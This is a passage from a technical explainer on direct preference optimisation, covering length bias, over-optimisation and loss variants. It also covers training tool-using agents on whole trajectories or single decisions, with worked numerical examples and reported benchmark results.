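$$m_\theta-\beta\lambda\,\max\!\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)$$

With $\lambda=5$, the policy that lowered both responses has an adjusted margin of −0.5 and a loss of 0.974. The policy that raised the chosen response keeps its margin of 0.5 and its loss of 0.474, so the loss now distinguishes the two policies.

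A simpler change is to add an SFT term on the chosen response. Meta did this for Llama 3, with a coefficient of 0.2, and the term has also been used in tool-use training. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, an SFT term stopped refusals from falling, but filtering raised them more. The term also trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, so it suits data where those responses are good. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, the chosen responses came from weaker models. SFT alone on those responses lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the full preference pairs raised it to 64.5.

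### Length growth

After DPO, a model may write longer answers that are no better. One cause is training data in which the chosen response is usually the longer one. In the pairs that Curci and colleagues built from Qwen models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, the chosen response was longer 82% of the time, so always picking the longer response would match most of the labels. In the original dataset, the figure was 55%.

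The loss can add to the problem because it sums log-ratios over tokens. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of each token by an average of 0.02 in both responses. If the chosen response has 500 tokens and the rejected one has 100, their log-ratios are 10 and 2. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin is 0.8, even though the average increase per token is the same for both. A difference in length therefore makes the margin easy to increase.

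The clearest sign of length bias is a steady rise in the average length of sampled answers while their quality stays the same. A judge that favours long answers will rate them as better, so the comparison should control for length, as the current version of the AlpacaEval chat benchmark does. Longer answers are not always a fault. After reinforcement learning, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model's answers averaged 253 tokens. After subsequent DPO training, they averaged 495 tokens, the model's AlpacaEval score rose from 25.9 to 59.4, and its scores for following instructions stayed within one point.

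*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem by adding a length penalty to the objective. With a penalty of $\alpha$ per token, the same derivation as for DPO adds $\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ to the margin, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. When the chosen response is longer, this term supplies part of the margin, so the policy needs to change less to fit the preference. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the loss computes the probabilities of long responses, and reports better results with answers 10–40% shorter.

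Dividing by length is now the more common remedy. The margin in length-normalised DPO divides each response's implicit reward by its number of tokens:

$$\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}$$

In the example with 500 and 100 tokens, both log-ratios average 0.02 per token, so the margin is zero. Meng, Xia and Chen's *SimPO* (2024) also divides by length but drops the reference policy. It compares the two responses' average log-probability per token and requires the chosen response's average to be higher by a fixed amount, $\gamma$.

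Length normalisation can't fix biased data. If nearly all the chosen responses are longer, the policy can still learn to avoid ending an answer early. Curci and colleagues used the length-normalised loss throughout, and models trained on their single-pair datasets still performed badly. Developers can check in a few seconds how often the chosen response is longer, and rebalance the pairs before training.

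### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation in RLHF using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels and optimised policies against the second model. Past a certain point, further optimisation lowered the gold model's score.

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found consistent over-optimisation with DPO, IPO and SLiC in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, at different levels of KL divergence from the reference policy.

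The cause is similar in both methods. A finite set of pairs gives only a rough estimate of what people want. The DPO policy is always the best policy for its own implicit reward, so any error in that reward is also an error in the policy. Further training on the same pairs keeps raising the margin. Once the policy has learned what the pairs have in common, it can raise the margin further only by fitting their accidental features.

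Larger and more recent models show the same pattern. Olmo 3's developers found that performance rose to an optimum that depended on the task, then fell with further training. They therefore chose the learning rate and the amount of data by experiment.

A sign of trouble is that the margin and accuracy on the preference pairs keep improving while the quality of sampled answers stalls or falls. Very high accuracy can also be a warning. In Curci and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the training pairs was about 27% higher with data from two models than with the original dataset, but the resulting models were worse. For one pair of models, a simple classifier could separate the chosen from the rejected maths answers almost perfectly by formatting alone.

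The first remedy is to stop training earlier. It takes little extra work to save checkpoints during the single pass and compare answers sampled from them. A lower learning rate or a higher $\beta$ also slows the drift. Mahadik and colleagues recommend choosing a model by its scores on several chat benchmarks, then checking that its other abilities haven't declined. If the fault appears in every checkpoint, the pairs need to come from more varied models.

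Online DPO replaces old pairs with new ones, so the policy can't keep fitting the same chance patterns. It can still learn the judge's mistakes, so it's important to evaluate it on tests not used in training. The Apertus team kept a separate set of benchmarks for this. On the main set, their preference training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 49.3% to 54.8%, and degenerate outputs became rarer.

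### Variants of the loss

Researchers have proposed many changes to DPO. Besides DPO-Positive and SimPO, two of the best known are KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) and ORPO (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024).

| Variant | How it differs from DPO | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-Positive | Penalises any fall in the chosen response's probability below its reference value | Likelihood displacement |
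| ORPO | Combines an SFT loss with a term that compares the odds of the two responses; has no reference policy | Likelihood displacement, through the SFT loss |
| SimPO | Compares average log-probabilities per token; has no reference policy | Length growth |
| KTO | Learns from single responses marked good or bad | None of the three; it is for data that don't come in pairs |

None of the four variants prevents over-optimisation, and the two without a reference policy also lack the baseline that DPO uses to measure drift. The variants do not necessarily outperform DPO with good settings either. In the Tülu 3 team's comparison, the SFT model scored 55.7, the better of two SimPO runs 52.9, ordinary DPO 55.2 and the best length-normalised run 57.3. The team tried more settings for the length-normalised loss than for the others, which gave it an advantage. That loss has nevertheless remained the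 usual choice in open recipes, including those for Olmo 3 and the offline stage of Apertus 1.5.

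## Training on whole tool-use trajectories

A tool-using model's actions alternate with output from the tools and replies from the customer. The simplest way to apply DPO is to treat the whole trajectory as the response, so that a successful and an unsuccessful attempt at the same request form a preference pair. The loss hardly changes, but its derivation needs more care, and one label now covers many decisions.

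### Which tokens count

The policy and the reference policy face the same shop and the same customers, so the environment's factors in a trajectory's probability, $P(o_t\mid s_t,a_t)$, cancel in the log-ratio:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(o_t\mid s_t,a_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(o_t\mid s_t,a_t)}=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

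The trajectory-level loss is the usual $-\log\sigma(m_\theta)$, where the margin $m_\theta$ is $\beta$ times the difference between this sum for the chosen trajectory $\tau_w$ and the same sum for the rejected trajectory $\tau_l$. Only the action tokens contribute terms to the sums, and the loss can be computed without knowing how the environment behaves.

The training code has to enforce this. It handles a trajectory as one long text, and the network gives a probability to every token, including those that the tools returned. These probabilities are the network's own predictions of the tool output, not the true $P$, so they don't cancel. If they stay in the loss, the policy learns to predict the tool outputs in successful trajectories and to treat those in failed ones as unlikely. A single error message can contain more tokens than all the actions together. The usual remedy is a mask that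 is 1 for tokens the policy wrote and 0 for everything else:

```python
def trajectory_logprob(token_logprobs, is_action):
    # one row per trajectory; is_action is 1 for the policy's own tokens
    return (token_logprobs * is_action).sum(dim=-1)
```

The results can go straight into the earlier `dpo_loss` function. The masked text stays in the input, because later actions depend on it.

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of the mask on four models that solve maths problems by writing Python code and reading its output. Masking raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and by 1.2 to 2.4 points on the harder MATH set. In one of the paper's examples, badly written code returned long, meaningless output, which a model trained without the mask would have to learn to predict.

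### Normalising terms at later states

In the original derivation, $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancelled because both responses answered the same prompt. Applied to a single action, the same formula gives

$$r(s_t,a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+\beta\log Z(s_t)$$

A sum over a trajectory therefore contains a normalising term for every state. Two attempts at the same request share their first state, so the first term cancels. Once an action or observation differs, the later states differ too, and a longer trajectory has more of them, so the remaining terms need not cancel. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, give this as the reason ordinary DPO doesn't suit multi-turn tasks.

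However, the formula above treats each action as if nothing followed it. The best policy also considers where an action leads. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected reward from state $s$ onwards, net of the drift penalty, and let $u(\tau)$ be the reward for the whole trajectory. Xiong and colleagues work backwards from the last action and find that, for a trajectory with $T$ actions,

$$u(\tau)=V^*(s_1)+\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(V^*(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big]\Big)$$

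The last sum measures how much better or worse each new state was than expected. If a tool always returns the same output for the same call in the same state, every term in that sum is zero. The later normalising terms then cancel within each trajectory, whatever its length, and $V^*(s_1)$ cancels between the two trajectories. *2D-DPO* (2024) writes out these steps for single tokens. The derivation of trajectory-level DPO is therefore sound for a code interpreter, but not for a simulated customer, whose replies to the same message can vary.

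Suppose the model asks customers which colour they want. Whatever it does next, the task succeeds with the half who answer and fails with the half who leave. The value of the next state is 1 or 0, with an average of 0.5, so the luck terms are 0.5 and −0.5. They account for the whole difference in reward between a success and a failure, so the correct margin for the pair is zero. DPO still increases the margin, partly by lowering the probability of a good closing message to a customer who left.

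The error grows with the randomness of the environment. Xiong and colleagues suggest training a value network to estimate the luck terms and including them in the margin, but leave this to future work. They add that this would make the distinction between DPO and reinforcement learning less clear.

### ETO: pairing failures with expert successes

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, proposed an early method for training on whole trajectories, exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO). It has five steps:

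1. Fine-tune the model on expert trajectories, with the observations masked.
2. Let the model attempt every training task once and record its reward, a number from 0 to 1.
3. Pair each attempt with the expert trajectory for the same task. The one with the higher reward is the chosen trajectory. Discard the pair if the rewards are equal.
4. Train on the pairs with DPO, using a frozen copy of the current policy as the reference policy.
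5. Return to step 2 with the new policy.

ETO was tested on three simulated environments: WebShop, a shopping site; ScienceWorld, a text world for school science experiments; and ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. Expert trajectories averaged 4.9 turns in WebShop, 14.4 in ScienceWorld and 10.1 in ALFWorld. The table gives average rewards out of 100. Every row except GPT-4's is for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning adds the model's own successful attempts to the SFT data.

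| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new variations | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new variations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no training | 63.2 | 64.8 | 64.4 | 42.9 | 38.1 |
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

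These scores are now out of date, but the comparison between methods is still useful. ETO's largest gain over SFT was on the new ScienceWorld variations. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on successes, gained much less there, so the failures contained useful information. PPO did worse than SFT on ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, which Song, Yin and colleagues attribute to its instability. A better-tuned PPO run might have narrowed the gap.

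When the loop was repeated, rewards on WebShop and ScienceWorld rose for two rounds and then began to fall. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and later rounds left the model worse than the SFT model. Song, Yin and colleagues think the model overfitted to the tasks and expert trajectories, which were the same in every round.

Xiong and colleagues trained models over three rounds, using different problems in each. The model attempted each problem 30 times, and they paired a random correct attempt with a random incorrect one. GSM8K accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model rose from 77.5% after SFT to 81.5%, 82.5% and 83.9% after the three rounds. The new problems are a likely reason the gains continued. As in ETO, they replaced the reference policy after each round. When they kept the SFT model as the reference throughout, the final accuracy was only 79.9%. However, replacing the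 reference means that nothing limits the total drift from the SFT model.

Building preference pairs from a model's own attempts requires a model that sometimes succeeds. Without SFT on expert trajectories, ETO lowered Llama 2's WebShop reward from 17.9 to 12.5. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning instead raised it to 48.4, and adding ETO then raised it to 51.2. Attempts labelled successful also need checking. Xiong and colleagues found that a model could write the correct answer from memory after faulty reasoning, so they removed successes in which the model had ignored an error from its last piece of code.

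The same loop works for conversations. In *TO-GATE*, Dou and Liu (2025) trained a model to ask clarifying questions before doing a task, such as recommending a book. The model held ten conversations with a simulated user, and another model that knew the user's tastes wrote an ideal answer. The conversation that made this answer most probable became the preferred example, and the one that made it least probable became the rejected example. Dou and Liu report a 9.32% improvement over earlier methods. Their loss does not correct for luck in the simulated user's replies.

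### DMPO: one normalising term for every state

Shi, Yuan and colleagues changed the objective so that it has a single normalising term. Their method, direct multi-turn preference optimisation (DMPO), penalises drift in the state-action occupancy measure, which describes how often a policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=\frac{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi)}{1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}}$$

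Here the steps run from 0 to $T-1$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. In imitation learning, researchers use such constraints to bring a policy that has made a mistake back to states the expert visited.

The new objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. Its solution has a familiar form:

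$$d^{\pi^*}(s,a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\,\exp\!\big(r(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

The occupancy measure sums to 1 over all state-action pairs, so $Z$ no longer depends on the state. But a trajectory's discounted reward still contains $\beta\log Z$ multiplied by $1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}$, which depends on the trajectory's length. DMPO therefore divides each trajectory's discounted reward by this sum before applying the Bradley-Terry model. Each reward then contains $\beta\log Z$ exactly once, so the term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

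The remaining step is to express the occupancy measures in terms of the policies. The probability of reaching a state and acting there is a product of everything that happened up to that point. The environment's factors cancel as before, which leaves the log-ratios of the actions so far. Adding them up over the trajectory gives the margin

$$m_\theta=\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\varphi(t,T_w)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}-\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\varphi(t,T_l)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}$$

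$$\varphi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

The result is trajectory-level DPO with a weight on each action. With six steps and $\gamma=0.9$, the weights are 1, 0.79, 0.59, 0.42, 0.27 and 0.13. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, so do the weights on every action after the first.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues compared DMPO with DPO on ETO's three benchmarks, using rejected trajectories that included repeated actions and meaningless text. DMPO scored higher in eight of ten comparisons, usually by one or two points. It scored lower on the familiar ALFWorld tasks with both base models, by 4.1 points with Llama 2. As the failed trajectories got longer, DPO's performance fell quickly, while DMPO's stayed stable.

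The DMPO paper also reports a rerun of ETO with the noisy trajectories removed. DMPO scored 72.4 on the familiar ScienceWorld tasks, against 68.5 for ETO, but the two scored within a point of each other on WebShop and the new ScienceWorld variations. ETO's original ScienceWorld scores, 73.8 on familiar tasks and 65.0 on new variations, were higher than DMPO's 72.4 and 61.7, so the comparison depends on the details of each run.

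It is also unclear why DMPO helps. Shi, Yuan and colleagues call the loss an approximation, because some policies that the objective favours may be impossible when each state contains the whole history. Ordinary trajectory-level DPO is already exact when the environment isn't random, so DMPO's gains there may come from giving later steps less weight, which limits the damage from long, noisy failures. Consistent with this, the best $\gamma$ was small for noisy trajectories and larger for clean ones.

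### The credit problem

A trajectory-level label doesn't show which action caused a failure. Suppose the model in the earlier jacket example does everything right until step five, when it selects extra large by mistake. It can't edit the order again, so it does the best it can by admitting the error and passing the case to a person.

With $\beta=0.1$, the first DPO update multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by −0.05 if the action is in the failed trajectory and by 0.05 if it is in the successful one. The table shows the net multiplier, or push, on the failed trajectory's actions for two successful trajectories it could be paired with.

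| Step | Action in the failed attempt | Good action? | Push if the success had the same first four steps | Push if the success took a different route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the order | Yes | 0 | −0.05 |
| 2 | Checks the stock | Yes | 0 | −0.05 |
| 3 | Looks up the rules on edits | Yes | 0 | −0.05 |
| 4 | Asks the customer to confirm | Yes | 0 | −0.05 |
| 5 | Changes the jacket to extra large | No | −0.05 | −0.05 |
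| 6 | Admits the error and hands over | Yes | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If the successful attempt began with the same four actions and observations, the upward and downward pushes on those actions cancel. If it checked the stock before looking up the order, nothing cancels, and the five good actions in the failed attempt are pushed down as hard as the mistake. Suppose training lowers the failed trajectory's log-probability by 6, spread evenly over its six actions. Each action then becomes 0.37 times as likely, so a correct look-up would fall from 90% to 33%, and the wrong edit from 30% to 11%. If the entire reduction had applied to the wrong edit, its probability would be below 0.1%.

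DMPO makes this case worse because, with $\gamma=0.9$, it gives the first look-up a weight of 1 and the wrong edit only 0.27. Its weights suit tasks where the decisive mistakes come early. Song, Yin and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in ETO, which assumes that the model goes wrong from the first step.

Trajectory-level training can still work because the good actions in failed trajectories also appear in successful ones. Over many pairs, the updates that raise and lower the probability of a correct look-up tend to cancel, while a mistake that occurs mainly in failures becomes less likely. Rafailov and colleagues show in *From r to Q* that DPO can in principle learn the value of each token from labels on whole sequences. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) calls this form of credit assignment theoretically elegant but hard to extract.

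The averaging needs more data as tasks get longer. *InT* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning on maths problems, warns that with hundreds of steps the noise from misplaced credit can overwhelm the learning signal. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) adds that trajectory-level DPO has high variance when two trajectories end similarly but differ in quality along the way. In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) reran ETO with a 9-billion-parameter model on τ-bench, a customer service test with a simulated user. The success rate averaged 20.9%, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points. They attribute this to the variance of learning from full trajectories, though the simulated user's randomness may have contributed.

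*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical training lessons, cites a comparison in which pairing whole runs lowered the success rate by about 6.5%, and recommends pairing single steps instead. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) searches failed trajectories for steps where a different action would have led to success, and trains only on those steps.

### Keeping several ways to succeed

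A task may have several good solutions, but training on success and failure doesn't specify how the policy should divide its probability among them. Xiong and colleagues found that preference training raised the share of problems solved when a model had only a few attempts at each. With more than 16 attempts, the trained models did about as well as the SFT model. Training had made correct solutions more likely without increasing the number of problems the model could solve.

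*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) adds an entropy term to the objective to keep more solutions. The term rewards the policy for spreading its probability more widely. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead give the policy an explicit target in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*.

Direct diversity optimisation (DDO) starts from a successful trajectory and restores the environment to a state partway through. A larger expert model proposes different actions from that state and continues each one to the end of the task. DDO labels each action a success or failure according to the outcome of the trajectory that followed it. It then pairs a successful action with a failed one and applies the ordinary DPO loss to the pair.

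DDO sets a target for the odds between two successful actions. If the reference policy favours one over the other by 4 to 1, DDO raises these odds to the power $\alpha$, which Ko and colleagues set to 0.5, so the target is 2 to 1. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 would keep the original odds, and 0 would make the actions equally likely. DPO, by contrast, could keep increasing the odds without limit if one of the two became the chosen action.

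Ko and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on WebShop and two text-based games, BabyAI and BabaIsAI. The table shows averages over the three benchmarks. Coverage is the number of different successful solutions divided by the number of attempts. The tie-aware row uses the Rao-Kupper model described earlier.

| Method | Success rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 66% | 0.36 |
| DPO | 68% | 0.31 |
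| Tie-aware DPO | 65% | 0.31 |
| DDO | 76% | 0.40 |

DPO solved slightly more tasks than SFT but found fewer ways to solve them. Sampling more randomly from the DPO model raised its coverage to 0.39, but its success rate was still only 67%. Variety also helped the model recover when Ko and colleagues replaced one action in a successful BabyAI trajectory with a different valid one. The DDO model still finished the task 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for DPO.

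All the preference-trained models in the table used the branching data, which also helped DPO on its own. Compared with pairs of separate attempts, the branches raised DPO's success rate from 76% to 84% on BabyAI and from 78% to 94% on BabaIsAI. Among the pairs of separate attempts, 79% diverged in the first fifth of the trajectory, whereas more than half of the branched pairs diverged in the second half. The later two attempts diverge, the fewer good actions DPO pushes down, as the two columns of pushes in the jacket example show.

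DDO needs an environment that can return to an earlier state and whose responses aren't random. A test copy of the shop's database may allow this, but a real order that can be edited only once doesn't. The experiments also used one small model family in simulated environments.

### When to use whole trajectories

Whole trajectories are the natural unit of comparison when quality depends on the combination of actions. A model might ask five reasonable clarifying questions when two would have been enough. No single question is the mistake, but comparing two complete conversations can show that the shorter one is better.

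They are also practical when the only label is the final outcome and single steps cannot be judged reliably. In ETO's own test on WebShop, single-step pairs labelled by the final reward did worse than whole trajectories. The approach suits short tasks with predictable tools, where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same request. It works poorly on long tasks when most failures come from one late mistake, and it is risky when success depends largely on what a customer happens to say.

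If several attempts succeed, developers can pair the failure with the one that shares the most opening steps with it. In tasks where the user behaves randomly, they can repeat each attempt's actions several times to see how often the outcome changes by chance. If the two attempts often swap outcomes, they make a poor training pair.

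## Training on single tool-use decisions

A pair of whole trajectories shows that one attempt went better than another, but not which action caused the better result. Developers can instead pair two actions from the same state. In the jacket example, the model has looked up the order, checked the stock and received the customer's confirmation, and now has to edit the order. The chosen action changes the jacket to large, and the rejected one changes it to extra large. Everything before the edit is part of the prompt, so the loss contains no terms that raise or lower the probability of the earlier, correct actions.

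The loss is the ordinary DPO loss, with the state $s_t$ as the prompt, action $a_w$ as the chosen response and action $a_l$ as the rejected response.

The shared state also removes a difficulty in the derivation. Trajectory-level DPO is exact only when the environment isn't random, because it can't separate good decisions from good luck. For a single decision, let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, net of the drift penalty. The best policy then satisfies

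$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

$V^*(s)$ is the same for both actions, so it cancels, and the correct margin is the difference between their $Q^*$ values. This holds even when customers are unpredictable, because $Q^*$ averages over everything they might do. The main practical problem is getting a reliable label, since the label has to show which action works better on average and a tool-use record shows only what happened once.

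### Labels from people and automatic checks

Meta labelled single decisions on a large scale for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, annotators compared two possible next messages from the model in the same tool-use dialogue. If both had major problems, the annotators edited one of them. The chosen or edited message was then added to the dialogue, and the annotators moved on to the next message. A message could be a tool call or the model's reasoning about a tool's output. Annotators couldn't rank or edit the tool outputs.

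This kind of labelling is slow, so Meta first fine-tuned the model on synthetic tool-use data to give annotators less to correct. Annotation started with single-turn tool use and moved on to tasks with several steps.

A program can replace the annotator if it can judge an action directly. The web-browsing pipeline in *What Broke & Why* has a checker that passes or fails every step. The pipeline groups steps from different attempts by goal, web address and a fingerprint of the page's structure. It then pairs a passing action with a failing one from the same group, such as setting a priority field to "High" and setting it to "Low". The labels depend on the checker's accuracy, and it may pass a step that looks reasonable but causes problems later.

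*RaTA-Tool* (Mattioli, Turri and colleagues, 2026) used tool rankings to build preference pairs. Its model writes a description of the user's task, and a search program finds the tool with the most similar description. For each request, the model wrote five descriptions. The one that ranked the correct tool highest became the chosen response, and a random one of the other four became the rejected response. DPO raised average accuracy by at most 1.4 points over SFT. The gain may have been small because many pairs were ties. If four of the five descriptions rank the correct tool first, the rejected one has a three-in-four chance of also ranking it first.

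### Branches of a search tree

Some records of tool use already contain alternative calls. ToolBench is a dataset of tasks that use 16,464 real web APIs, and ChatGPT solved these tasks by depth-first search. When ChatGPT gave up on a sequence of calls, it returned to an earlier state and tried different calls. Each record is therefore a tree, but earlier training used only the successful path.

In *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) also used the abandoned branches. Wherever a branch leaves the successful path, the action on the path becomes the chosen one and the first action of the branch becomes the rejected one. In one example, a user asks for the details, reviews and offers for a phone charger. After the model has fetched the details and reviews, the chosen action fetches the offers, and the rejected one fetches the details again.

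The 42,192 trees yielded 69,393 preference pairs. TP-LLaMA is a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained first by SFT on successful steps, then on 8,202 of the pairs. It needed an average of 22.6 steps per task, compared with 32.1 for the SFT model. Its gain in success depends on the measure used.

| Measure of success, averaged over six test sets | SFT | TP-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a final answer without an apology | 53% | 65% |
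| Revised measure, judged by one version of GPT-3.5 | 29% | 36% |
| Revised measure, judged by another version | 50% | 53% |

The original measure counts almost any final answer as a success, so a model can improve its score by giving up less often. Chen, Wang and colleagues note that TP-LLaMA tends to attempt a partial answer where other models abandon the task. The revised measure checks whether the answer resolves the request, and also passes tasks that the judge considers impossible. TP-LLaMA's gain is smaller on this measure, although limits on access to the web interfaces reduced the number of usable tests.

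An abandoned branch is weak evidence that its first action was wrong. ChatGPT may have made a later mistake, or a web service may have been down. The errors are also ChatGPT's, and the model being trained might never make them. These problems may be one reason more data didn't help. In small-scale tests with about 41,000 pairs and four times as much SFT data, success on the hardest test set was 36%, compared with 61% for the final model.

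### Continuing each action to its outcome

A better test of an action is to take it and see whether the task succeeds. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, built simulated environments that can return to any saved state, with programs that check the final result. They first trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with SFT on 30,395 successful trajectories, then built preference pairs as follows:

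1. The SFT model attempts a task, always choosing its most probable next token. The environment saves its state before each decision, for up to ten decisions.
2. At each saved state, the model samples two alternatives to its original action.
3. The environment returns to the saved state for each alternative, and the SFT model continues from there to the end of the task.
4. The checking program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. If one action led to success and another to failure, they form a pair.

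A task needs at most 21 complete attempts, one original and two alternatives at each of ten states. The continuations determine the label, but only the two diverging actions enter the loss. The actions averaged about 70 tokens each, after a shared context of about 3,340 tokens. If the actions at a state all succeed or all fail, the state yields no pair, so the policy isn't trained to avoid an action that works as well as the alternatives.

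Yuan and colleagues collected 1,150 pairs in this way and ran one pass of DPO.

| Benchmark | Before training | SFT | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, customer service | 52.4 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| BFCL v4, function calls over several turns | 30.4 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| MCP-Atlas, varied tools | 16.9 | 52.8 | 56.2 |

SFT accounts for most of the improvement, but training on the 1,150 pairs, a small dataset, added another two to three points on each benchmark. Some of these gains come from only a few tasks. The version of MCP-Atlas used has 89 tasks, so a gain of 3.4 points is three more successes. On BFCL, the score rose by 8 points on tasks with a missing parameter and fell by 1.5 points on tasks with a missing function. On τ²-bench, the whole gain came from the retail tasks, since the telecom score stayed at 96.5.

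One continuation can still give the wrong label, especially if the environment is random. Suppose the model finishes a task 70% of the time after a good action and 40% of the time after a worse one. With one continuation each, only the good action succeeds in 42% of cases, and only the worse one in 12%. The other cases are ties, which produce no pair, so about 22% of the pairs are labelled the wrong way round. Comparing average success over five continuations of each action would halve this to about 11%, but would take five times the computation. Yuan and colleagues made the model's continuations deterministic, which removes one source of randomness. However, a good action still gets a bad label if the model always makes a mistake later.

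### Taking the expert's action as chosen

Agentic-DPO, the method that Chen and Yuille compared with ETO, starts from expert trajectories, such as those used for SFT, and doesn't run the environment. It assumes that the expert's action at each state is the right one and takes the wrong one from the model being trained.

Training begins with SFT on the expert trajectories, and a frozen copy of the result becomes the reference policy. Then, in each of up to five rounds, the method takes a new set of expert states and builds pairs in four steps:

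1. Sample four possible next actions from the current model, without carrying any of them out.
2. Discard any action that a program can't parse.
3. Discard any action equivalent to the expert's, meaning the same tool with the same arguments once differences such as their order have been removed.
4. Of those left, take the action with the highest probability under the current model as the rejected one. If none is left, skip the state for this round.

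Choosing the most probable wrong action focuses training on mistakes the model is likely to make. Sampling two to four actions worked better than sampling one, but sampling more than four added little.

#### One pair, from state to loss

At the point where the model has to edit the jacket order, the expert calls the edit function with order 4417 and size large. Suppose the current model samples these four actions:

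| Sampled action | Log-probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to large, with the arguments in another order | −2.5 | Discarded as equivalent |
| Edit to extra large | −2.0 | Becomes the rejected action |
| Ask the customer to confirm again | −3.0 | Not used, because it is less probable |
| An edit call with a bracket missing | −4.0 | Discarded as unreadable |

The loss adds an SFT term on the expert's action to the DPO loss:

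$$-\log\sigma(m_\theta)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(a_w\mid s_t)$$

Here $\lambda=0.5$, and the margin $m_\theta$ uses a version of $\beta$ that shrinks as the actions get longer:

$$\beta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{0.008}{\sqrt{\max(|a_w|,|a_l|)}}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an action. Without this scaling, a long message to a customer could have a much larger effect on training than a short tool call, simply because it contains more tokens. If both edit calls have 40 tokens, $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ is about 0.00126.

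Suppose the expert's call starts with a log-probability of −0.4 (a probability of 67%) and the extra-large edit with −2.0 (14%). The table shows the loss before training and after training has corrected the mistake.

| | Expert's edit | Wrong edit | DPO loss | SFT term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 67% | 14% | 0.693 | 0.200 | 0.893 |
| After | 90% | 0.7% | 0.691 | 0.050 | 0.741 |

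The log-ratios have changed by 0.3 and −3.0, so the margin is $0.00126\times3.3$, or 0.004. The DPO loss has barely changed, even though the wrong edit is now about 20 times less likely. The weight on the pair is still almost exactly 0.5, so the reference policy, which acts only through this weight, has almost no restraining effect.

The SFT term takes over that job. It also guards against likelihood displacement, in which the probability of chosen responses falls. This is more likely when the chosen and rejected responses are as similar as these edit calls. Chen and Yuille prove that, at the start of training, both terms push the model's scores in exactly the same direction if the rejected actions are sampled from the reference policy.

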